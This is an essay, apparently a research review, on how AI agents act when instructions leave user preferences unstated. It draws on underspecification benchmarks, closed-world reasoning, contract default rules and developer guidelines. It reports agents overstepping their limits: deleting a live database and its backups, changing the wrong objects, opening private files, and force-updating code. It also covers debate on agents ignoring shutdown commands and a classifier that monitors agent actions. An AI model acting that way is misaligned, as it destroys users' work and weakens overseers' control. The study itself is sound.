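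Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that a whole prior or set of reward functions is correct. Others see some disobedience as desirable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether an agent should ignore a command from someone who is likely to choose badly. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee proper shutdown behaviour in an assistance game. Two of these are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The latter fails if a user has just spotted a passport in the stack, out of the robot's sight.

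Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect it to work well unless the prior gives some probability to a good approximation of the true reward. They mention a robot that describes terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour. In Lavaland the target is yellow, lava is red and grass is green. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so any weighted sum of colour values gives the target the combined score of lava and grass. A robot that dislikes both lava and grass must therefore dislike the target. No choice of the three weights represents the true reward, so being uncertain about them does not help the robot find it.

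A person's corrections can mislead a robot that has no feature for what the person cares about. If a user pulls the robot's arm away from some papers near a vase, and the robot has a feature for the vase but not for the papers, it may conclude that the user was worried about the vase. It then becomes more careful with the vase and no more careful with the papers. Andreea Bobu and colleagues have proposed that a robot should estimate how well any of its candidate rewards explains what a person did, and learn little from behaviour that none of them explains. The robot could also respond to a poor fit by asking what it has missed. But it needs input from the person to notice a poor fit, so it cannot detect a missing feature this way if the user is out of the room.

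Language models can describe far more of a kitchen than a short list of features can, so missing features are less of a problem. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls worrying years earlier that a robot told to clean a room would not know to spare a house of cards. She says a model such as Google's Gemini now contains the knowledge that the person probably cares about it. Her current concern is that developers do not yet have a way to make this knowledge part of what they train a model to pursue. Asking the model is promising but unreliable. In her example, a model rejected a plan to make people merely think they were happy when it had to explain its answer, but accepted the plan when it had to reply only yes or no. This single example from a talk does not show how often such reversals happen, but it illustrates how an agent could have the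 knowledge that the papers matter and still act as if their weight were zero.

### Caution without a model of preferences

Penalties for side effects can make an agent cautious even if it has no beliefs about what the user wants. Relative reachability, which failed Shah and colleagues' battery test, penalises the agent for making states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and others developed after his work on whitelists, gives the agent additional goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them.

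Under either penalty, a robot would have much more reason to avoid burning the papers, which it could never restore, than to avoid putting them on the table. This holds even if the robot has never seen papers before, provided it can represent what happens to them. An open-world robot whose weight on the papers averages zero lacks this reason to avoid burning them if it maximises expected reward and cannot ask.

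But the penalties depend on what the robot can undo or still achieve, not on what the user minds. Scrubbing off an old stain may be just as irreversible as scrubbing off a child's chalk drawing. Carrying the papers to another room is easy to reverse, but it could cause a lot of trouble for a user who needs them in the next five minutes. As with a whitelist, the robot has no reason to ask the user, because the answer would not change the penalty.

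### Conditions for greater caution

An open-world default can make the kitchen robot more cautious about unfamiliar papers only if the robot's observations distinguish them from things it already has permission to move. Otherwise, it will treat the old permission as covering the papers. The rewards it considers possible must also include some under which the user minds the papers being moved.

The robot then needs a decision rule that accounts for this possibility. It can have a prior that leans towards harm, or plan for the worst case with the papers' current position as the baseline. It can also ask or defer, if someone who knows the answer is available before it does anything irreversible and the answer is worth the interruption. Without such a rule, an open-world robot may well move the papers as readily as a closed-world one.

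## What do current AI agents do when instructions leave preferences unstated?

Several studies published in 2026 put language-model agents in roughly the kitchen robot's position. In these agents, a language model proposes actions, such as deleting a file, and a surrounding program called a harness carries them out and returns the results to the model. Unlike the robot, these agents have no reward term or list of objections that researchers could check for a missing entry, so researchers give them underspecified instructions and record what they do. An instruction is underspecified if it and its context don't settle what to do, to which object, or how far to go.

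Mistakes about unstated preferences can be serious. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent, reportedly working on a task in a test environment, deleted the company's live database and backups. The instruction had not confined the agent to the test environment.

### Vague instructions for coding agents

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench from 69 kinds of routine task in running software, such as deleting old branches of code, undoing a release or silencing an alert. They produced 32 versions of the instruction for each task, or 2,208 in all, by varying three things separately:

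- **Intent**, in four steps, from a fully stated action to one the agent has to work out.
- **Target**, in four steps, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Possible damage**, in two steps, from a contained setting to a shared or live one, where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

In the kitchen, "deal with the papers" would leave the intent vague. If there were three stacks on the floor, "bin the old ones" would leave the target vague. Telling the robot to use the shredder instead of the recycling box would increase the possible damage.

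The versions of a task have the same files, tools and correct action and differ only in the wording of the instruction, so differences in an agent's behaviour can be put down to that wording. A program compares the system before and after each run. It records a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more, and an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. The agents do not need approval for each action, but they can stop and ask a question.

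Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses. None of the models was among the strongest of 2026, so the results may not hold for those that were.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
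| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In the remaining runs, the agent usually stopped after analysing the task or making a plan, or ended without a useful reply. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5 percent.

The agents overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs. The paper's headline range of 55.8 to 67.8 percent is higher because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so neither range estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

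Vagueness about the target hurt performance most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9 percent when the instruction named the target uniquely to 8.6 percent when the target was vaguest, and the share in which the agent changed a wrong object rose from 9.6 to 75.1 percent. Vague intent reduced safe success less, from 50.9 to 29.4 percent. An agent that knows which object a request concerns can often work out what the user wants done with it.

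An agent could compensate for a vague target by acting less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in the Claude Code harness, acting in 65.3 percent of runs with the clearest targets and 36.4 percent with the vaguest. DeepSeek-v4's rate barely changed, from 82.9 to 81.3 percent.

Across all five combinations, the agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was high (64.0 percent of runs) as when it was low (65.5 percent). An agent that weighed the stakes would have held back more when the possible damage was high, just as the kitchen robot needs much better evidence before it moves irreplaceable papers without asking. However, the benchmark has only two levels of damage and conveys them only through wording, so some agents may not have recognised the danger.

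The agent also exceeded the proper scope more often when it worked on shared systems, where a change meant for one thing can affect others. In seven of the nine task categories, it typically had to change one self-contained object, and it exceeded the scope in 14.4 to 37.6 percent of runs. In the other two, it worked on shared systems that control traffic or infrastructure, and the figures were 59.8 and 77.2 percent.

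### When agents ask

Whether an agent asks depends on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect the Codex harness makes asking easier because it has a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this.

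All five combinations asked questions more often as the target became vaguer. Greater possible damage had less effect, raising the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code only from 42.0 to 47.1 percent. Ji and colleagues point out that a missing target suggests an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means, while danger alone does not. A robot about to shred some papers may be certain which papers the user meant, and so have no obvious question to ask, even though a question would be most useful then.

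### Restrictions nobody mentioned

The stack of papers raises a slightly different problem, because the user may have a restriction in mind without stating it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) test this and other omissions in *AM-BENCH*. They adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, totaling 20,160 runs.

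The researchers scored whether the agent completed the task separately from whether it respected the restrictions in the complete instructions, including any it had not seen. When agents had the complete instructions, they completed the task in 77.0 percent of runs and respected the restrictions in 98.7 percent.

| Missing from the instruction | Completed | Respected restrictions | Both | Asked |
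|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the goal was missing, agents often got stuck, and they asked about it in almost a third of runs. When the restrictions were missing, they completed as many tasks as before and seldom asked. This makes sense because an agent needs to know the goal to finish a task, but doesn't need to know what the user would have forbidden. The kitchen robot can likewise clean the whole floor without noticing that it lacks information about the papers.

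This looks very much like a closed-world assumption about restrictions, but the test does more than leave the user's restrictions unstated. In one task, the agent has to find times for a meeting. In the complete version, it is forbidden to open certain private files, and the tool descriptions include warnings that the tools expose protected information. In the version with missing restrictions, the ban and the warnings are gone. The agent is also told to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the private files are now described as that kind of material. This is close to an invitation to open them, and a careful human assistant might have done so too.

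When the restrictions were ambiguous instead of missing, agents respected them more often, in 46.6 percent of runs. They asked questions in only 5.8 percent of runs, hardly more than when the restrictions were missing.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. This raised the share of runs that were both complete and compliant from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the restrictions were missing, mainly because so few of those runs contained a question. These estimates are generous because they assume that the user supplies everything missing and because they ignore any violation before the question.

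### When the user is busy

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated user who could answer their questions. They removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks, creating 285 underspecified versions, and ran agents on each several times to see whether the missing details mattered. In some versions the agents always failed, in others the results varied, and in the rest the agents reliably worked out what was missing.

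The five models differed greatly in how often they asked the user questions. Depending on the benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 to 97 percent of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in 0 to 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on all the original versions of tasks that required various software tools. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47 percent of the underspecified versions when it had no user to ask, and on 78 percent when it did.

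Asking more questions did not always help. On code repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of trials and gained nothing from having a user to ask, but it still succeeded on 79 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.2 asked much more often, which raised its success rate from 69 to 91 percent. An agent can sometimes find a missing detail in the code, just as a robot might read "recycling" on a note attached to the papers.

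Pu and colleagues also tested what happens when asking questions seems to burden the user. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer its questions, was working on something else but available, or was a busy executive. The model attempted the same tool-use tasks in each case and was scored on the average share of intermediate goals it achieved. Without a user, it scored 39.3 percent.

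| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
| Busy but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Executive not to be disturbed | 124 | 56.0% |

The model asked the executive less than half as many questions as it asked the waiting user, but kept about two thirds of the benefit. It also asked more when the missing detail mattered. It averaged 0.99 questions per trial when the user was waiting and the task was impossible without the detail, and 0.22 when the user was the executive and the gap was harmless.

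One would expect this from an agent that weighs the value of an answer against the disruption of asking for it. But the descriptions also included instructions to avoid guessing with the waiting user and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details with the executive, so the model may just have been following them. A better test would change only how disruptive an interruption is said to be and leave out any advice on whether to guess.

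### Improving the questions

A single confidence level does not show whether an agent is unsure because the task is hard or because the request is unclear. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent give two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how much the user has left unspecified. If the second number is at least 0.5, the agent asks for clarification. The method needs no extra training and, unlike GOOD, does not keep a list of possible goals.

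Matsnev tested it with five models in a simulated household and a simulated shop, leaving half of the requests underspecified, such as a household request to put a mug "somewhere". The F1 score combines the share of underspecified requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were about such requests. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence level, and 36 percent higher than with a version that also remembered its earlier confidence levels.

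Those are relative improvements on low scores. The average F1 for the household tasks was about 0.68, and an agent that always asked would score 0.67, because half of the requests were underspecified. But Matsnev's method correctly decided whether to ask in about 68 percent of those tasks, compared with 50 percent for an agent that always asked. In the shop, it was right only about 49 percent of the time.

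The extra self-assessment may also have lowered task success, which averaged 28.6 percent across the study's five benchmarks with the single confidence level and 27.0 percent with the two numbers. Matsnev found that some agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and too little on the task. GPT-5.1 was also overconfident on every benchmark, which limits how much designers can rely on such reports.

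Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. It earns a reward when the answer makes the user's true goal more probable in its own estimation. If G is that goal, written out in L small pieces of text, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer, the reward is

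(1/L) · [ln P(G | x, Q, A) − ln P(G | x)].

The model earns zero reward for staying silent and a negative reward for a question whose answer makes the true goal seem less probable, which discourages it from asking about everything.

Deng and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6 percent without questions to 27.3 percent with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was slightly lower than without questions, at 23.0 percent. In a separate test with one agent, raising the limit on questions increased success at first, but then success levelled off or fell.

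The question-asking model steps in after the agent has used a tool and seen the result, which is a drawback when actions are irreversible. Asking afterwards works well when a search fails because the customer left out an order number, but it is too late if a robot has already shredded the papers it asks about.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which checks an agent's action before it is carried out. It allows the action only if the choice of tool, the tool's settings and the interpretation of the request can all be traced to the request, the tool's documentation or earlier results. For example, if a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests, that word doesn't show that the user wants them paid, so the guard can stop the agent and have it ask.

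On one set of recorded actions that did not match the user's intent, ProvenanceGuard had an error rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 44.3 percent when a language model judged each action on its own. On a second set, the rates were 18.7 and 32.4 percent. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful tasks, 13.0 percent compared with 31.2 percent. It works somewhat like a closed list of permissions, except that evidence in the context can add an action to the list, as explicit approval can.

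### Why might an agent act without asking?

One explanation for these results is that agents make a closed-world assumption. If the instruction doesn't mention a restriction on opening a file, the agent assumes there is none. This explanation fits the AM-Bench results best, despite the problem with the benchmark's wording.

It fits vague targets less well. If a user says "delete the old branch" and there are three old branches, the user wants one of them deleted. Reiter's rule would conclude of each branch that the user doesn't want it deleted, and together these conclusions contradict the instruction, as happened with the complaint about the papers or the laptop. An agent that picks a branch must therefore be doing something else. It may be assuming that the user has no objection to losing any of the three, which would be a closed-world assumption about objections, or it may be guessing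 which one the user meant.

Agents tested on UnderSpecBench seem to guess when preferences are unstated. Ji and colleagues report that the agents inferred a plausible target from nearby information and acted on it without checking. Such an agent assumes that the user has a preference but treats its own guess about it, which is often wrong, as correct. A robot that throws away the dustiest stack because it looks oldest makes this kind of mistake.

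Training may also teach agents to finish tasks even when they have doubts. Ji and colleagues suggest that rewards for completion encourage agents to act, though they did not test the idea. It gets some support from the fact that how often agents ask depends on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the waiting user more than twice as many questions as it asked the executive, and Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in one harness as in the other. The missing information was the same in each comparison, so failing to notice it can't be the only reason agents don't ask. But these comparisons don't show that rewards for completion are the cause, since a model could also learn not to bother people from examples of human work.

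The explanation may also differ between models. In the same harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 percent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7 percent.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of behaviour, so researchers could test them by changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | Closed-world assumption | Confident guess | Training to finish |
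|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how likely the user is to object | Near zero for anything unmentioned | Low only where the context suggests it | Sometimes high, but the agent acts anyway |
| Raise the possible damage | No change | More questions, unless the agent is certain | Little change |
| Say that the list of restrictions is incomplete | More questions | Little change | Little change |

To ask about likelihood, a researcher could pause a run just before the agent acts and question a copy of it. Using a copy matters because Matsnev's results suggest that making an agent report its doubts can affect how well it does the task. The researcher would still need to check the reports against what users want, since agents tend to be overconfident.

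UnderSpecBench already varies how much damage an action could do, and agents' behavior changes little in response. This is evidence against the idea that agents guess at unstated preferences while allowing for doubt. The result does not distinguish a closed-world assumption from the effect of training agents to finish tasks, because either would produce little change. Testing more levels of damage would help, as would including dangers the agent can see for itself, such as a label showing that a database is live.

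Incomplete lists provide the most direct test of a closed-world assumption. A researcher could compare "Leave the vase alone, that's the only thing I mind about" with "Leave the vase alone, though there are other things I mind about". The second instruction would give an agent a reason to ask about the papers if it had been acting freely only because it took the list to be complete. An agent that was sure the papers were rubbish, or that had learned to finish the task no matter what, would have less reason to change its behaviour.

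Testing the effect of training requires two copies of the same model, one trained with a reward for completed tasks and the other with a reward that also counts violations and useful questions. If the second copy asked more often while both gave the same estimates of how likely the user was to object, the reward would have changed how the agent acts on its uncertainty, not how uncertain it is. Deng and colleagues' comparison of training methods comes closest to this test. Their question-asking model averaged 1.3 questions per task with the full reward and 2.4 when the reward did not account for how probable the goal had been before the question. But they trained only the model that asks questions, not the agent that decides whether to act.

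## When may an agent treat silence as permission?

Every action changes something that nobody has mentioned. When the kitchen robot mops, it wets the tiles, uses detergent and makes noise, none of which the user has mentioned. If the robot had to establish that the user accepts each change before making it, it would never start. Standing still also has effects the user hasn't mentioned, such as blocking the way to the fridge when the robot is in the doorway.

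The objection applies to a robot that leaves everything open and will not act while anything relevant is unknown. Boutilier's factory robot could not act because it could not rule out a hidden preference about where to put the equipment. A robot that maximises expected value avoids the objection because it can keep an open record and still act on its estimate of what is likely.

The robot could ask about each change instead. But if every question subtracts 0.5 points, as in the earlier example, twenty questions cancel out the 10 points for a clean floor.

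### What constant questions do to the answers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97 percent.

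A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, since most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. The later post describes a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. That may explain why so few refused overall, but it doesn't explain the decline.

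Careless approval is also poor evidence of what someone wants. Suppose the kitchen robot's user is as inattentive as these testers, so that a user who minds about the papers refuses only 13.6 percent of the time, while one who doesn't mind always approves. With a prior of 0.3 that the user minds, the probability that a user who has just approved the move still minds is

0.3 · 0.864 / (0.3 · 0.864 + 0.7) ≈ 0.27.

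The robot has interrupted the user and learned almost nothing.

Some people respond to permission prompts by switching them off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. An agent that asks about everything can therefore end up with blanket permission.

Asking fewer, larger questions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted a better plan, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully. The kitchen robot could similarly describe its whole route and what it intends to move, instead of stopping to ask about each object.

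Waiting for an answer can also harm the user. If the dishwasher leaks and water spreads towards the papers, a robot that won't touch them until the user comes home will let them soak. In Shah and colleagues' example of a toy train that needed a new battery, waiting would also do harm, though less. Even when nothing is at risk, the user loses time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that when an agent keeps asking for approval, the user can't start a large task and walk away.

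### Closing part of the world

An agent can avoid much of this by making a closed-world assumption about some things and leaving others open. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) showed how to do this with a planner for a "softbot", a software robot that carries out tasks by issuing UNIX commands.

The softbot keeps two databases. One contains facts, such as "paper.tex is in the directory /tex". The other contains statements about which parts of the first are complete. Golden and colleagues write such a statement as LCW(Φ), for "local closed world". It means that every true instance of Φ is in the first database.

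The UNIX command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. After running it in /tex, the softbot records the files it found and adds the statement

LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)),

meaning that it now knows every file f whose parent directory is /tex. If it then needs to know whether some other file is there, it looks for the file in the first database and doesn't find it. It checks whether the second database implies completeness for this kind of fact. If so, the answer is "false", and otherwise it is "unknown".

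The kitchen robot could use the same procedure. Suppose its facts are to_clean(kitchen) and objects(vase), and its only completeness statement is LCW(to_clean(x)).

| Question | Is it in the record? | Is the record complete on this? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the robot clean the kitchen? | yes | yes | yes |
| Should it clean the bedroom? | no | yes | no |
| Does the user object to it moving the vase? | yes | no | yes |
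| Does the user object to it moving the papers? | no | no | unknown |

The robot needs a good reason for each completeness statement. Golden and colleagues stress that their softbot isn't assuming anything about /tex, because it has run a command that returns a complete list. A user can list every room to clean for the same reason an airline can publish a complete timetable, but nobody can list every object they value.

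A smaller list is more manageable. If the robot asks whether there is anything on the kitchen floor that it should leave alone, and the user looks and says "only the papers", the robot can add

LCW(on_floor(x) ∧ objects(x)).

The robot may now move the stool on the floor without asking, but it still knows nothing about the objects on the table. A glance around the floor is less reliable than "ls -a", so the robot might reasonably rely on this statement when moving things but not when throwing them away.

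The robot must also notice when a list stops being complete. If the softbot knows the length of every file in a directory and someone moves a new file in, it has to measure only that file to know them all again. Moving a file out leaves its knowledge complete. Similarly, if a child drops a drawing on the kitchen floor after the user has answered, the robot needs to ask only about the drawing. The planner assumes that nothing changes without its knowledge, which is unrealistic in a house with a child. The softbot relaxes this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times, and a household robot would probably need fairly short ones.

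Completeness statements also let an agent know when it has finished. To print every file in a directory, the softbot first gets a complete list and then prints each file on it. A robot told to clean every room downstairs also needs a complete list, because if it treated its list of rooms as open, it could never conclude that no room was left.

Golden and colleagues tested the softbot on 22 file-handling problems, 9 of which had no solution. With completeness statements, it executed 55 steps. Without them, it executed 724 and ran out of time on eight problems, because it kept looking for information it already had. On a second set of 14 problems, all solvable, it executed 55 steps with the statements and 140 without. The statements reduced the number of steps most when the softbot had to establish that what it was looking for did not exist. These tests involved files, not preferences, but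 a robot that cannot tell when a list is complete has the same reason to keep asking questions.

Others formalised this idea before Golden and colleagues. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* lists five versions, including theirs, the earliest from 1989. In *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas give an inference method for robots and other agents with incomplete information, and consider an open-world assumption generally necessary in most realistic robotics. In all of this work, the agent still needs another way to decide about whatever remains open. For the kitchen robot, that includes the papers, the noise and the wet tiles.

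### Default rules in contract law

People who sign contracts cannot foresee everything either. When a contract doesn't cover the issue in dispute, a court applies a default rule, a term that holds unless the parties agreed otherwise. Courts often choose the term that most parties would have wanted, which saves people from having to write it down.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), argue that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that at least one party does not want. This "penalty default" gives the better-informed party a reason to speak before the contract is signed. They apply the idea to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for the lost profits because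 the carrier had no reason to expect them. After this ruling, a miller who stands to lose a lot from a delay has a reason to say so, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

Both kinds of default are useful in the kitchen. Most people would probably let a cleaner lift a stack of papers and put it back, so the robot could do this without asking. This would spare users some questions, and a user who disagreed could say so.

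Throwing the papers away calls for a penalty default, but it is less obvious whether the user or the robot should bear the penalty. The user knows what the papers are. If silence allowed the robot to throw them away, a user who knew the rule and had seen the papers would have a strong reason to mention them, but a user who was out of the room would lose them. The robot knows that it is about to throw something away. If silence forbids this, the robot has to tell the user its plan before it can clear the floor, which gives the user a chance to object. Silence should probably forbid irreversible actions, because the user can't easily foresee them and the robot always can if it plans ahead.

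Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare reward functions with incomplete contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They discuss a robot that, as in Amodei and colleagues' example, knocks over a vase because its reward covers only its task. A worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it. Law and custom supply the missing term, and the worker can predict that the employer and others would hold them responsible for breaking the vase. A robot that only maximises its stated reward has nothing comparable to supply what the reward omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to learn how a community judges conduct, which they distinguish from learning one person's preferences.

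The comparison is weaker for enforcement. A worker who misjudges an unwritten term may lose pay or a job, and a court can eventually rule on what the term was. The robot has to predict that ruling, and a penalty affects its behaviour only if its designer has given it a reason to avoid penalties.

### Norms that come with a job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) proposes replacing preferences with norms as the target of alignment. An AI system with a narrow job should follow standards that suit its task, context or role, while a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

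On this view, the robot can ask what a good cleaner would do instead of working out what the user wants done with the papers. A good cleaner would perhaps lift the stack, mop underneath and put it back in the same order, without reading it or throwing any of it away. This also works for a user who has never thought about the papers and so has no preference for the robot to discover.

Role norms are less helpful where people disagree about the role. Some households expect a cleaner to tidy a desk, and others would be annoyed. Existing norms also reflect what human cleaners can do. A human cleaner could hardly memorise every page while moving a stack, so there has been little need for a norm against it. A robot with a camera, however, might record the visible pages simply while navigating. People need time to agree on norms for such cases, and until they do, a robot still needs to ask or hold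 back.

### Rules that developers have written

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Much of the detail below comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI published a new edition in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. Anthropic published a version of its counterpart, a constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue.

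OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to consider everyday preferences that users leave unstated. OpenAI's model should assume that users have roughly the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, and should avoid trivial questions. This resembles a default rule based on what most parties want. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model assumes the user wants non-stop flights, but lists this assumption with the dates and a budget of $4,000 and asks for corrections before booking anything. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect standards users might not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language they are already using.

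The new edition of the Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that the model may consider what a user might want on reflection, but may not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. In an example reported by Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model compares job offers for someone. It may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it.

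Both companies come much closer to a closed list for the model's goals and the scope of its work. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model may pursue only goals that its instructions state or logically imply. It may help a user decide what to say to a difficult colleague, but must not message the colleague on its own initiative. For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on a scope that covers subgoals, acceptable side effects and when to pause. The model must then stay within that scope, even if exceeding it seems best for the user, and ask if it needs more. OpenAI also warns against making the scope so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything. Anthropic reaches a similar position in its constitution by asking what an exemplary professional would do in Claude's place. Such a professional stays within what they have been asked and authorised to do.

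If the kitchen robot followed the scope rule strictly, and its scope covered only mopping, it would have to contact the user about the leaking dishwasher instead of rescuing the papers. A better scope would include simple emergencies, but the user and the robot would have to identify them in advance.

Both companies most clearly want the model to ask or hold back when an action is irreversible. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the model show the user the list of newsletters first and archive the emails instead of deleting them. If the user's preferences remain unclear, the model should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable in all the plausible cases. Anthropic's constitution says that stopping for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task,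 and suggests that Claude ask its question and carry on with other work, or make choices that are easy to reverse. It calls for special caution before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI changed its rule on side effects from a root-level rule, which no user can override, to a user-level rule, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports consulting a Claude model, whose answer was that it made no practical difference. Under OpenAI's system, hints and context can override only the weakest rules, called guidelines. A user can therefore tell the model not to worry about side effects, but the model may not infer this from silence. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully follow the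 document.

Claude Code's auto mode enforces such rules in software. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, partly because the user can review the edits through version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that can block them. The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, when a user said "cancel my job", an agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

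Golden and colleagues' softbot treats a missing fact as false when its record is known to be complete. Auto mode allows edits the user hasn't mentioned because mistakes are easy to find and undo. The kitchen robot could use both reasons, skipping the bedroom because the list of rooms is complete and lifting the papers because it can put them back.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It did slightly worse on real cases, letting through 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. It blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The sample of 52 is small, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product in both tests. In most of the errors Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one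 user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced update, which can overwrite earlier work. A robot told to "clean the kitchen floor" could make the same mistake about the papers, because they are in the way of the job the user requested.
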